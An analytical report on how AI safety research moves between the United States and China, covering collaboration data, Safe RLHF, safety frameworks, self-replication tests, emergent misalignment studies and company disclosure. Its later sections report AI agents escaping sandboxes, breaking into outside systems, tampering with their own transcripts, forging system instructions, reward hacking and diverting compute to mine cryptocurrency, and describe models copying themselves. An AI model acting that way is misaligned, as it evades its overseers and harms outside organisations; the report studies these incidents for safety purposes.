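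The United States and China publish so much that they could be each other's most frequent partner and still work together less than their size would predict. Gallo and colleagues illustrate the difference between the number of joint papers and their share of a country's collaborations with France's partners in 2021. Italy wrote 198 AI papers with France and Tunisia only 52, but France accounted for about 5 percent of Italy's international collaborations and nearly 15 percent of Tunisia's.

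More recent evidence points to a decline. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications and told The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) that American and Chinese partnership in AI peaked in 2019. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, said he had seen very few collaborations, if any. Ren was giving his own impression, and neither he nor Zhang was speaking about safety research in particular. The data showing China as the largest partner end in 2022, so that finding may not still hold in 2026.

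Some of the research that the United States and China no longer exchange directly may still pass between them through third countries. Gallo and colleagues found that France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel had grown closer to both the United States and China, while Britain and Germany had moved towards the United States and away from China. An alignment method developed in China could therefore reach American researchers through Canadian ones, and a count of direct citations would not show it.

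### Researchers who move

All these figures sort papers by the author's employer, which is a poor guide to nationality. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, tracked a sample of 675 authors from the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Of these, 100 had earned their first degrees in China and worked at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and 3 had gone elsewhere.

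KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* cites a later figure from the Paulson Institute, an American think tank. In 2022, graduates of Chinese universities made up 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American organisations. A good deal of American research is therefore done by people who studied in China, can read Chinese papers in the original and may know their authors. If alignment resembles chemistry, Chinese work is most likely to reach American readers through these researchers.

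The ten who left may have carried as much in the other direction. One of them, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and returned to China, where he founded Moonshot AI in 2023. American start-ups now build products on its Kimi models. Ten people are too few to support a general claim, but they show that a few returnees can have a large influence.

The sample does not cover younger researchers who had not yet published at NeurIPS in 2019. Sheehan and Zhuang see signs that more of them are choosing to stay in China. Chinese institutions employed 11 percent of the sampled NeurIPS authors in 2019 and 28 percent in 2022, while the American share fell from 59 to 42 percent. A professor at a leading American public university told The Wire China that his department now finds it very hard to attract any applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. If fewer Chinese students train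 in the United States, fewer Chinese authors will have the kind of American contacts that halved the citation discount in chemistry.

### Limits on meeting

Chinese researchers have faced visa delays and the threat of outright bans since 2018. Sheehan and Zhuang note that in late 2025 daily flights between the two countries were still below 30 percent of their pre-pandemic level. Suspicion also discourages contact that no rule prohibits. Ren told The Wire China that colleagues worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university.

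On March 23, 2026, the California-based foundation that organises NeurIPS published a handbook that ruled out submissions from institutions under American sanctions. The handbook linked to a broad government database that included Chinese AI companies such as Megvii and CloudWalk. *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the China Computer Federation called on Chinese researchers to stop submitting papers and reviewing for the conference, and that other professional bodies followed.

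The organisers withdrew the rule after four days and apologised. They blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers and said they had meant to refer only to a narrower list, aimed at drug traffickers and terrorist groups. The China Computer Federation accepted this explanation, according to Dagens' *China boycotts US AI conference*. The China Association for Science and Technology, the country's largest federation of scientific societies, did not accept it, stopped funding travel to NeurIPS 2026, and said it would not count papers accepted there when it assesses researchers.

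It is hard to say how much the boycott affects alignment research. One Chinese scientist who had helped run the review process told The Wire China that many of his peers would not submit, for fear of harming their careers. Nobody has reported how many of them work on safety. Those who stay away can still post their papers online, where Americans can read them, so the boycott limits conversation more than access to research. It may also distort later citation counts, because work that moves to Chinese-language venues drops out of databases such as ETO's.

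China restricts travel too. The News International's *China boycotts global AI conference following restrictions from US-sanctioned research entities* reports that regulators barred two executives of the AI start-up Manus from leaving the country while reviewing the company's sale to Meta. This commercial case is not evidence of a general ban on researchers.

According to NeurIPS (2026), the main conference runs in Sydney from December 6 to 12, with official satellite meetings in Atlanta and Paris. Chinese researchers can therefore attend without an American visa, but they cannot use the association's money to do so.

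## Which safety methods, datasets and models has each side taken from the other?

A paper's methods section is better evidence of borrowing than a citation because it normally names the starting model and the data used. Company technical reports sometimes name them too. The best-documented case of Chinese borrowing is a training method from Peking University, and much of what went into it was American.

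### From human feedback to Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) builds on ordinary training on human feedback, which it credits to a 2017 paper by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind and to later work by OpenAI and Anthropic. It aims to fix a problem reported by Anthropic's researchers, who found that helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict. For example, a model can avoid harm by refusing every awkward question, but that makes it useless, and a model rewarded for being helpful will also help someone planning a crime. Annotators who must give one overall verdict on two answers have to resolve this conflict themselves, and they do so inconsistently.

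The group took American models and data as well as the idea. Its starting model was a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, which Stanford researchers had made by training Meta's LLaMA on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers. Many of the first training questions came from public safety datasets, including Anthropic's, and the group used OpenAI's GPT-4 as one of the judges of its results.

The method works as follows.

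1. **Annotation.** Crowdworkers mark each answer as safe or unsafe, and an answer counts as safe only if it poses no risk under any of 14 headings. They then compare two answers to the same question and rank them separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness.
2. **Reward model.** A model learns from the helpfulness rankings to give each answer a score R. The probability that people find answer A more helpful than answer B is σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores mean 50 percent, and a lead of 2 means about 88 percent.
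3. **Cost model.** Another model learns a score C from the harmlessness rankings, with a higher score for a more harmful answer. It also learns from the safe and unsafe labels, which fix the meaning of zero, so that harmful answers score above it and harmless ones below.
4. **Training under a limit.** The developers adjust the language model's parameters, θ, to earn as much reward as possible without exceeding a limit on cost.

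Ideally the limit would apply to every answer the model could give, but nobody can check them all. Dai and colleagues therefore limited the average:

maximise J_R(θ) subject to J_C(θ) ≤ 0

Here J_R(θ) is the average reward of the model's answers, and J_C(θ) is their average cost plus a number d, which the developers choose. A larger d forces the average cost further below zero. To solve the problem, they used the Lagrangian method, a standard technique that turns a limit into a penalty:

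min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0, of [ −J_R(θ) + λ · J_C(θ) ]

The multiplier λ sets how heavily training penalises harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one answer has a reward of 5 and a cost, or harm score, of 3, and another has a reward of 2 and a cost of −1. When λ is 0.5, the first answer scores 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 and the second 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, so training favours the more harmful answer. When λ is 1, the first scores 2 and the second 3, so training favours the less harmful one. Training alternates between adjusting the model and adjusting λ. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to images, states that λ rises while the average cost is over the limit and falls once it is under.

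The weight on harmlessness can also be fixed in advance. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Very high or low weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and moderate weights still did worse than one adjusted during training.

After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on the group's test questions fell from 53.08 percent to 2.45 percent. Human judges also found the final model more helpful than the original, by a rating margin equivalent to winning about 89 percent of comparisons. Much of that success probably came from the setting, since Alpaca had little safety training to begin with, the group wrote its own test questions, and the conversations were only one turn long. Still, ranking helpfulness and safety separately made annotators more consistent. They agreed with each other 69 percent of the time on helpfulness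 and 67 percent on safety, compared with 62 percent when they gave a single verdict.

The Peking University group gained from American openness, since it would otherwise have had to build its own versions of LLaMA, Alpaca and Anthropic's questions. It released its code and data in return, though it was not required to. The gain in helpfulness is a small example of capability spillover, in which a safety method also improves a model's general abilities.

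### What other researchers did with Safe RLHF

A limit on the average can still allow a few very harmful answers if many others are very safe. Later researchers have worked on this problem and on reducing the resources the procedure requires. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists several of their methods. HC-RLHF replaces the limit on the average with a guarantee that holds with high probability, RAD constrains the whole distribution of harm scores, and SafeDPO replaces reinforcement learning with simpler supervised training. The paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against harm while the model is writing its answer.

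*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also start from the Peking University formulation, though the latter uses a fixed penalty where Dai and colleagues adjusted theirs. This is real uptake of a Chinese method by researchers, because both papers restate its equations and change particular terms in them. Using Safe RLHF to train a released model would be much stronger evidence of its practical value, but no large American company appears to have said that it has done so.

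### BeaverTails and Microsoft

American companies have found more use for the data. The same Peking University group published *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of questions and answers with safety labels under the 14 headings. According to *Representation Noising* (2024), it holds 333,963 question-answer pairs, with answers from Alpaca-7B to questions that drew on an earlier set. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of Anthropic's "helpful and harmless" preference data, traces BeaverTails back to that data. Its search for open alternatives to Anthropic's dataset found only two close relatives, one of them BeaverTails. Public datasets with separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness were therefore scarce, and the Chinese group supplied one.

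Microsoft used BeaverTails to make its small Phi-3 models safer. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes how the company trained the models, attacked them, collected the failures and trained them again. The training data combined Microsoft's own examples with public datasets, and the paper names two of these, BeaverTails and one from Anthropic. Over several rounds, the harmful content that the models produced in response to hostile questions fell by 75 percent on average.

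Microsoft did not test the models with and without the Chinese data, so it isn't possible to say how much of that fall was due to the data. Its engineers also had GPT-4 write new answers to raise the quality of the public datasets, so what survived from BeaverTails may have been mostly the questions, some of which had originally come from Anthropic. Microsoft gained a wide range of harmful questions at almost no cost, but it could probably have written its own.

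The rewriting may also have mattered because one BeaverTails category covers controversial topics and politics. A developer who reused the original labels would have adopted the annotators' view of what was harmful in that category. Microsoft tested its models against its own internal standard and noted that the standard's categories did not necessarily match those of the public datasets.

*Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) cites the same two datasets, again with changes, and so does *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025). For Phi-4-Mini, Microsoft also used machine translation to extend its safety data to other languages. This is the best documented case from 2025 of a Western developer using Chinese safety work in a released model, though it involves data, not a method. Microsoft may have since stopped using BeaverTails. *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (2026) names four other public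 safety datasets, though that model handles images and needs different examples. One of the four is Think-in-Safety, which Lou and colleagues published in 2025. If they work in China, this would be a newer case of Microsoft using Chinese safety work, but the Microsoft report gives only their names.

When Dai and colleagues released BeaverTails, they warned that someone could use it to train a model to be harmful rather than safe. Safety researchers now do this in experiments to learn how to protect open-weight models. *Representation Noising* used 18,106 harmful questions from BeaverTails, each with a harmful and a safe answer, both to attack a model and to train it to resist the attack. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) used the unsafe answers in a smaller version of the dataset for the same kind of attack. The Minzu University project on official Chinese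 values also drew on bad answers from Dai's group. Once a dataset is public, its creators and their government have little control over how others use it.

### Superalignment and Constitutional AI

Concepts are harder to trace than datasets, because a developer can use one without downloading anything. For example, in Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, developers write a list of principles, and a model criticises and revises its own answers against that list. A model also supplies the preference judgements that people would otherwise give. Any company with a capable model can do this with its own list. Dai and colleagues cite Anthropic's paper, but they paid crowdworkers for their judgements, so the citation isn't evidence that they used the technique.

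The influence of "superalignment" is clearer. OpenAI made the word popular in 2023, when it set up a team of that name. Concordia AI describes two Chinese papers on the subject from early 2025. Researchers at Alibaba combined two approaches that OpenAI researchers had proposed, debate between models and using a weak model to supervise a strong one. They found that a debate between two strong models made a weak model a better supervisor.

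The other paper, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the social media company Xiaohongshu, tested whether people who can't judge an answer directly could judge a criticism of it, or a criticism of that criticism. People often found this easier and did it more accurately, but current models did poorly at criticising their own work in the same way. Knowing about this weakness is useful to an American laboratory because any plan to have models check each other depends on their criticising work well.

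The word "superalignment" has since appeared in the name of a Chinese laboratory as well as in papers. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists a Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment among its affiliations.

Peking University's survey *AI Alignment* is the most ambitious Chinese attempt to supply concepts of its own. It sets robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality (RICE) as the four objectives for an aligned system, and describes this as an explicit choice about how broadly to define the field. It divides the field into learning from feedback, learning when conditions differ from those in training, assurance and governance, and arranges these in a cycle, with evidence from testing used in the next round of training. The survey is useful to students anywhere, but it mostly arranges research that others had done, much of it American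 and British. There is little sign that American developers use its framework to organise their own work.

### Safety frameworks

In 2023, Western companies began publishing self-imposed rules that tie precautions to test results. Each company names dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds for them and promises stronger safeguards when a model reaches a threshold. Chinese institutions have adopted this structure and usually acknowledge the borrowing.

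*Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which sets out Shanghai AI Laboratory's 45-degree line, also distinguishes a "red line" of extreme risk from a "yellow line" that gives early warning of it. The paper presents the yellow line as complementing and extending frameworks such as Anthropic's responsible scaling policy. According to Concordia AI, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology also referred to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks when it asked the Chinese signatories of a safety pledge for details of their practices.

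Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI turned the two lines into a full framework in July 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) explains that a model near a yellow line needs more protection and oversight, while crossing a red line can lead to limits on its further development or release. One red line is making harmful biological agents easier to obtain and spread. The framework prescribes testing for this with benchmarks such as WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, both from American organisations. It has therefore adopted American tests as well as the idea of the two lines, which probably also makes Chinese results easier for Americans to interpret.

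The laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) in the same month, reporting results for seven areas of risk. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed even a yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation. The report gives Americans a second opinion from testers who don't work for the companies they usually hear from.

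The newer *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* extends the borrowed structure to open-weight models, which Western frameworks handle badly. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), who work for Concordia AI and the Chinese company Z.AI, point out that many standard precautions assume a developer can restrict access, watch for misuse or withdraw a model, and that none of this is possible once anyone can download the weights. For each stage of risk management, they identify the precautions that fail and propose substitutes. For example, they recommend lower warning thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, because nobody can add protection after release.

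Z.AI releases open-weight models, so it has a commercial interest in rules that permit them. But American developers of open-weight models have the same problem. Americans also had some part in the work. Stephen Casper, a lead writer of the Singapore Consensus, commented on the framework, and Concordia AI held one of the preparatory workshops in Shanghai with FAR.AI, a research organisation in Berkeley. The framework dates from November 2026, too recently for anyone to have adopted it.

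### Western essays in the Chinese media

Ideas about risk also spread through journalism, which leaves no citations. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026), by a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, measures some of this spread. The fellow collected mainland Chinese media coverage of four recent essays that predict superintelligent AI within a few years.

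The essays were Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", which calls for an American state project to stay ahead; "Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, on how states might deter one another; "AI 2027", a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others; and "The Adolescence of Technology", by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The search found 61 primary sources, of which "Superintelligence Strategy" accounted for only six, and "AI 2027" and Amodei's essay for more than 20 each. The fellow estimated that those two probably reached over a million readers each.

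Of the 61 sources, 85 percent took no position on the essay they described. Most summarised it seriously and faithfully, except that they tended to leave out competition between the United States and China, which is central to all four essays. Only 43 percent mentioned it, usually in passing. The figure was 60 percent for sources on "AI 2027" and 18 percent for those on Amodei's essay, which names the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. A financial news service published an almost complete translation of that essay without the paragraph on the Party, and a headhunting firm's translation replaced the Party with "large state entities".

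The fellow thinks editors made these cuts without state instruction, because the originals are freely available in China and some outlets did discuss the rivalry. That seems likely, though editors who know what might cause trouble can make such cuts without being told to.

The cuts remove little that matters for alignment. Chinese readers can still learn from these summaries why Amodei fears losing control of a powerful system, and they mainly miss his views on who should build it first. The study is better evidence that the essays reached Chinese readers than that they influenced them. A neutral summary may not persuade its readers, view counts don't show who was reading, and the suggestion that such commentary affects regulators relies on other research about how Chinese rules are made. The four essays also convey concerns about AI rather than methods for aligning a model, though a developer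 who shares those concerns may look for the technical papers.

There seems to be no matching study of how American media cover Chinese writing on AI risk. Chinese essays on the subject have attracted far less attention in English, and the language barrier must explain some of that.

### Fudan's test of self-replication

In December 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai used an American and British test and concluded that two AI models could copy themselves. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) notes that OpenAI and Google had run such tests on their own models and reported the lowest level of risk. The Fudan team tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, both open-weight models with about 70 billion parameters. It largely followed the companies' method, in which a model works through a software "scaffold" that lets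 it plan and give a computer commands. An attempt counted as a success if a separate, working copy was running at the end with no human help along the way.

Llama succeeded in 5 of 10 trials and Qwen in 9 of 10. With so few trials, the difference could easily be chance, but even five successes disprove the claim that models of that size could not do the task. Neither model ever refused the instruction. Pan and colleagues concluded that AI systems had already crossed a red line and warned of an eventual loss of human control.

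Fudan's findings differ from OpenAI's and Google's because the test conditions differed. The Fudan researchers told the models to replicate and gave them a local machine that already held the model's own files and had enough computing power to run a second copy. They also improved the scaffold by adding more planning steps, so their results are not directly comparable with the companies' figures. To escape from a company, a model would first have to obtain its weights, which the company guards, and then find a computer to run on. OpenAI and Google tested something closer to whether a model could escape, while Fudan tested whether it could install itself without those obstacles. The Fudan result is useful, but "surpassed the red line" overstates it.

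Pan and colleagues gave a fair reason for their choice of models. A copy of GPT-o1 would still depend on OpenAI's servers and would stop when OpenAI switched them off, so only a model whose weights are on the machine can produce an independent copy. The Fudan result is at least some evidence that open release makes loss of control worse. Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence of this, and so leave loss of control out of the list of risks in their open-weight framework.

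Chinese researchers have since addressed two of the weaknesses. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), also from Fudan, widened the test to 32 systems and found that 11 could replicate, and that this ability grew with the models' general capability. A team at Shanghai AI Laboratory dropped the instruction. Concordia AI reports that this team put 21 models in situations where copying themselves might seem sensible, such as a surge in workload or a cut in computing resources, and that over half showed some tendency to do it. The researchers designed the situations to invite that response, so the share is weak evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary use.

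The Fudan work gave American developers a warning about how much such tests depend on the choice of scaffold and model. The researchers had read the developers' reports closely enough to repeat their method. The work also gave Meta an independent test of its own model. The findings were available and widely discussed, but there is no record of an American company changing its evaluations because of them, so it is unproven that any of them used the findings.

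### Chinese models as laboratory material

Many safety experiments require a model's parameters. Researchers who trace behaviour to internal components, or who retrain a model to see what breaks, cannot do so fully through a company's online service. Open-weight models make their parameters available, and Chinese companies supply many of them. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that the model beat the largest Llama model on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests. An American who wanted to study the strongest open model at the end of 2024 therefore had good reason to choose a Chinese one. But few university laboratories can run DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, so smaller models such as Qwen's are more practical.

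Research on "emergent misalignment" depends on such models. The term describes a model that begins to misbehave on unrelated subjects after further training on a narrow set of bad examples. Researchers first reported the effect in early 2025, in OpenAI's GPT-4o and one of Alibaba's Qwen coding models. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), later work found it across model families and sizes, even when the further training changed only a tiny part of the model. Researchers still disagree about why the misbehavior spreads so far.

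*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared three versions of a model, one trained further on medical material, one on finance and one on sport. Each version answered 168 questions from outside its subject eight times, giving 1,344 answers per version. The medical version gave misaligned answers 26.8 percent of the time, the finance version 34.5 percent and the sports version 27.3 percent.

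They then took fixed pairs of answers, one misaligned and one not, and measured whether the extra training had made the misaligned answer relatively more likely. It had done so in 149 of the 150 comparisons in the main set. That result is less independent than it looks, because the medical version had written the answers. The measurement requires the exact probability that a model assigns to a given text before and after the extra training, which is easy to compute with the weights and often impossible without them.

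*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) recorded a model's internal activity in response to the test questions before any harmful training, and found that this activity could help predict how misaligned the answers to particular questions would later be. If the result holds up, a developer might be able to find a model's weak points before someone exploits them.

Western researchers gained a model to experiment on, and Alibaba learned about a weakness in its own models without paying for the research, though it did not make Qwen for this purpose and contributed no safety method. The West's gain is limited because the effect appears in many model families, and researchers without Qwen could use Llama instead. Chinese models also serve as ordinary points of comparison. For example, Microsoft's report on Phi-4-Mini compares the model's safety scores with those of a small Qwen model.

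### Does China supply the models and the West the concepts?

China appears to supply models and data, such as Qwen and BeaverTails, while the West supplies concepts, such as superalignment and scaling policies. This simple division fits the field's vocabulary fairly well. Shanghai's red and yellow lines extend a structure that Western companies had published earlier, and Chinese researchers took the term "superalignment" from OpenAI. The West has adopted no Chinese concept of similar standing. The 45-degree line, for example, is common in Chinese discussions of safety but hardly known outside them.

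The division does not hold for models and data. In 2023 the Peking University group built on an American model and American questions, and years later the Minzu University team was still using a descendant of Llama 3. The WMDP and LAB-Bench datasets also went from the United States to China. Whether researchers use the other country's models depends mostly on which country has recently released good open weights, and that can change within a year. China's draft export rules on model weights could also affect which models researchers use.

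Methods are the hardest to credit to one side. Safe RLHF is a Chinese intellectual contribution, and later researchers adopted its formulation, with its separate scores and its limit on cost. But constrained reinforcement learning existed before Dai and colleagues applied it to language models, and they cite its earlier authors. They combined two bodies of work that others had kept separate, as much Western alignment research also does.

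The evidence may also make the division look larger than it is. Authors routinely name the models and datasets they borrow, but a borrowed idea can be traced only if its user chooses to acknowledge it. Citation ratios would not distinguish between these two kinds of borrowing.

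## What do AI companies on each side disclose about the safety of their models?

Much of the knowledge about the safety of the strongest models exists only inside the firms that build them. A developer can test a model before anyone else has it, and it holds the logs when an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools on its own, misbehaves in training. University researchers learn about the test results and the misbehavior only if the company publishes them, which is usually optional. Colville, who now follows Chinese AI for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, notes that neither country generally requires companies to tell the public about serious incidents.

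### SemiAnalysis's count of Chinese releases

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, has made the widest attempt to measure disclosure by Chinese companies. According to The Indian Express, it reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and September 15, 2026 by nine developers (Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun). Only 31 releases, or 3.6 percent, had a published safety result that a reader could match to the specific model, and only nine releases had one at or before launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. The other 13 presumably came with a safety statement that did not meet the firm's definition.

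SemiAnalysis counted a result only if the company tied it to a named model and it concerned harmful output, resistance to jailbreaks, toxicity, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. General claims that a company had trained or tested a model for safety did not count, which rules out much of what Chinese companies tell the public. Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks* reports that DeepSeek has said it carries out safety assessments and adversarial testing throughout development, and that Alibaba's Qwen team lists principles such as reliability and human oversight. Outsiders cannot check either claim against a particular model.

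DeepSeek has also published the kind of result that SemiAnalysis was looking for. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* cites a figure in the company's technical papers showing that users could jailbreak its model up to three times as often as comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. DeepSeek said that a separate "risk control system" solved the problem.

The percentage depends heavily on what counts as a release. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), an Arabic news report, explains that the 857 releases comprised 741 product models and 116 research models, and that SemiAnalysis did not extend a main model's result to its other sizes and versions. If a company released a model in five sizes with two versions of each, and published thorough tests of only the largest, it would have one result for ten releases, or 10 percent,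 even though it had disclosed a good deal about the model that most needed testing. The rule is defensible, since a smaller version may refuse fewer harmful requests than the main one. But companies name their versions differently, and SemiAnalysis warned against using the percentages to rank them. Counting companies instead of releases would make disclosure look more favorable, because one tested model would be enough to count a company as disclosing.

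SemiAnalysis did not count American releases in the same way. Leading American companies have published safety reports for some major launches, but they also release small models and minor updates, so their rate would certainly be below 100 percent, though nobody seems to have calculated it. The 3.6 percent figure is good evidence that someone who downloads a Chinese model will rarely find a safety result for it, but weak evidence of the size of the gap between the two countries.

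SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests of dangerous capabilities that covered cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. This finding doesn't depend on how one counts variants. Shanghai AI Laboratory had published results on such risks in 2025, but a laboratory that tests other developers' models cannot report what those developers found before release.

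Chinese regulation partly explains this. SemiAnalysis noted that the binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and don't require developers to assess or publish risks from a model's capabilities. Companies presumably also hold many unpublished results from the tests in the national standard for generative AI services, but an American laboratory would learn little about loss of control from them.

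Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, on the World AI Conference in Shanghai, found that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance matter and give safety research little priority. Several people at the conference argued that American chip restrictions leave the laboratories with less computing power for testing. That may be true, but export controls were also the main Chinese grievance there, and a chip shortage would not stop a company from publishing results it already had.

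### What American system cards contain

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. American cards usually report how the model responds to harmful requests and attempted jailbreaks, whether it could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it showed signs of deception. In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for example, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Because the card is public, a Chinese developer whose next model may have similar abilities can read that warning.

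These documents are limited as evidence. The company chooses the tests, runs most of them and judges the results, and it often withholds details that another group would need to repeat them. Companies are also hard to compare, and a reader may not be able to tell from two long system cards which model is safer. Blockport's *US-China AI Gap Narrows; Safety Benchmarks Lag* summarises Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, which found that most frontier laboratories regularly publish scores for capability but not comparable ones for safety, fairness, security or factuality. Of the models it examined, only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the "responsible AI" benchmarks that Stanford tracks.

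American companies also withhold much that Chinese ones publish. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, notes that Chinese frontier laboratories have, with some exceptions, openly published details of their models, while the leading American models are proprietary. Roughly speaking, Chinese companies disclose more about how they built their models, and American companies disclose more about how theirs behaved in tests.

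The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) comes closest to comparing companies on one scale. In it, a panel of reviewers graded nine companies. The institute is an American nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, so it has an interest in the subject, but no obvious interest in favouring either country's firms. The five American and three Chinese companies received these grades.

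| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | F | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F |

All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, and no American company did. On current harms, however, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud did better than Meta and xAI. Overall, three American companies in the table appear to be some way ahead of the other American and Chinese companies. Such reviewers have to rely largely on public documents, so a failing grade may partly reflect tests that a company ran but did not disclose.

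Chinese companies have also been slow to publish their own safety frameworks. DeepSeek was one of the 17 Chinese companies that signed the December 2024 safety pledge (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A year later, Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* reported that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had no public safety frameworks. Z.ai has since helped Concordia AI write the framework for open-weight models.

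### Agents that reached outside systems

System cards describe a model at launch, so they are a poor guide to what happens when a company experiments with it internally. In 2026, accounts of incidents have been the best source on this. In July, OpenAI ran about 1,200 agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well models can exploit real software flaws. When tasks seemed impossible, agents found ways out of their sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test software. They left each other notes, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models.

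On August 26 OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and two American safety research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published an independent investigation. None of the agents had alerted a human, and METR found that at least a fifth had shown interest in tampering with their own transcripts. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* notes that both reports also appeared in Chinese. Three days after their release, *Science and Technology Daily*, the newspaper of China's Ministry of Science and Technology, ran an article that drew heavily on both.

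Hugging Face had already told the public about the break-in, so OpenAI was not entirely free to keep quiet. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In September the Australian government said that an OpenAI agent had breached a health portal. American companies have told the public a good deal about their failures, though keeping quiet is much harder when the victim is outside the company.

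Chinese companies have reported nothing as serious, but their technical papers do describe reward hacking, which OpenAI identified as a main cause of the Hugging Face break-in. Developers train an agent by scoring its work, and reward hacking occurs when the agent finds a way to raise the score without doing the job. In OpenAI's best-known example, from 2016, an agent learned to play a boat-racing game that also awarded points for hitting targets. It outscored human players by circling a lagoon and hitting the same three targets repeatedly, without ever finishing the race. An agent that searches the internet for the answers to a test is doing much the same thing.

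Colville has gone through what Chinese laboratories published on the subject in 2026.

- DeepSeek has been the most forthcoming. When it denied a model access to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, the model got there through other channels. It also tried to forge official system instructions and brought down some of the company's internal systems.
- Xiaomi and Z.ai reported that agents used the network access their sandboxes allowed to look for answers outside the test.
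- Moonshot reported that its Kimi K3 model sometimes crashed the company's systems in early testing, because more capable agents "explore more aggressively". It did not mention agents leaving the sandbox for answers. When the American start-up Frontier Security tested the model in August, in a sandbox that by mistake allowed access to some websites, Kimi went straight to GitHub.
- MiniMax was candid about reward hacking in mathematical proofs and chatbots but did not address sandboxes.

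DeepSeek also published remedies. The Straits Times' *China’s AI agents can lie and scheme* reports that the company tightened its access controls after its agents tried to get around them, and Concordia AI's October newsletter discusses DeepSeek's methods for countering reward hacking.

In a June paper on how to reward coding agents reliably, Alibaba's Qwen team concluded that no patch would eliminate reward hacking, because any system optimised for long enough towards an imperfect goal will exploit the imperfection. If so, developers would do better to keep improving their scoring and monitoring their agents than to look for a permanent fix. In late September Alibaba Token Hub, the business group that includes the Qwen team, compared Qwen3.8 with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most inclined to try to leave its sandbox to find answers, and Qwen3.8 also tried.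 The researchers did not measure whether the attempts worked. Alibaba had a commercial reason to find a rival's model worse, but it also disclosed its own model's attempts, which is some evidence that the comparison was not just marketing.

The most serious Chinese case involved ROME, an Alibaba-linked agent. Its developers reported that, without being told to, it connected an Alibaba Cloud computer to an outside machine and diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Security systems detected and stopped it, and there was no evidence that it had established itself on the outside machine.

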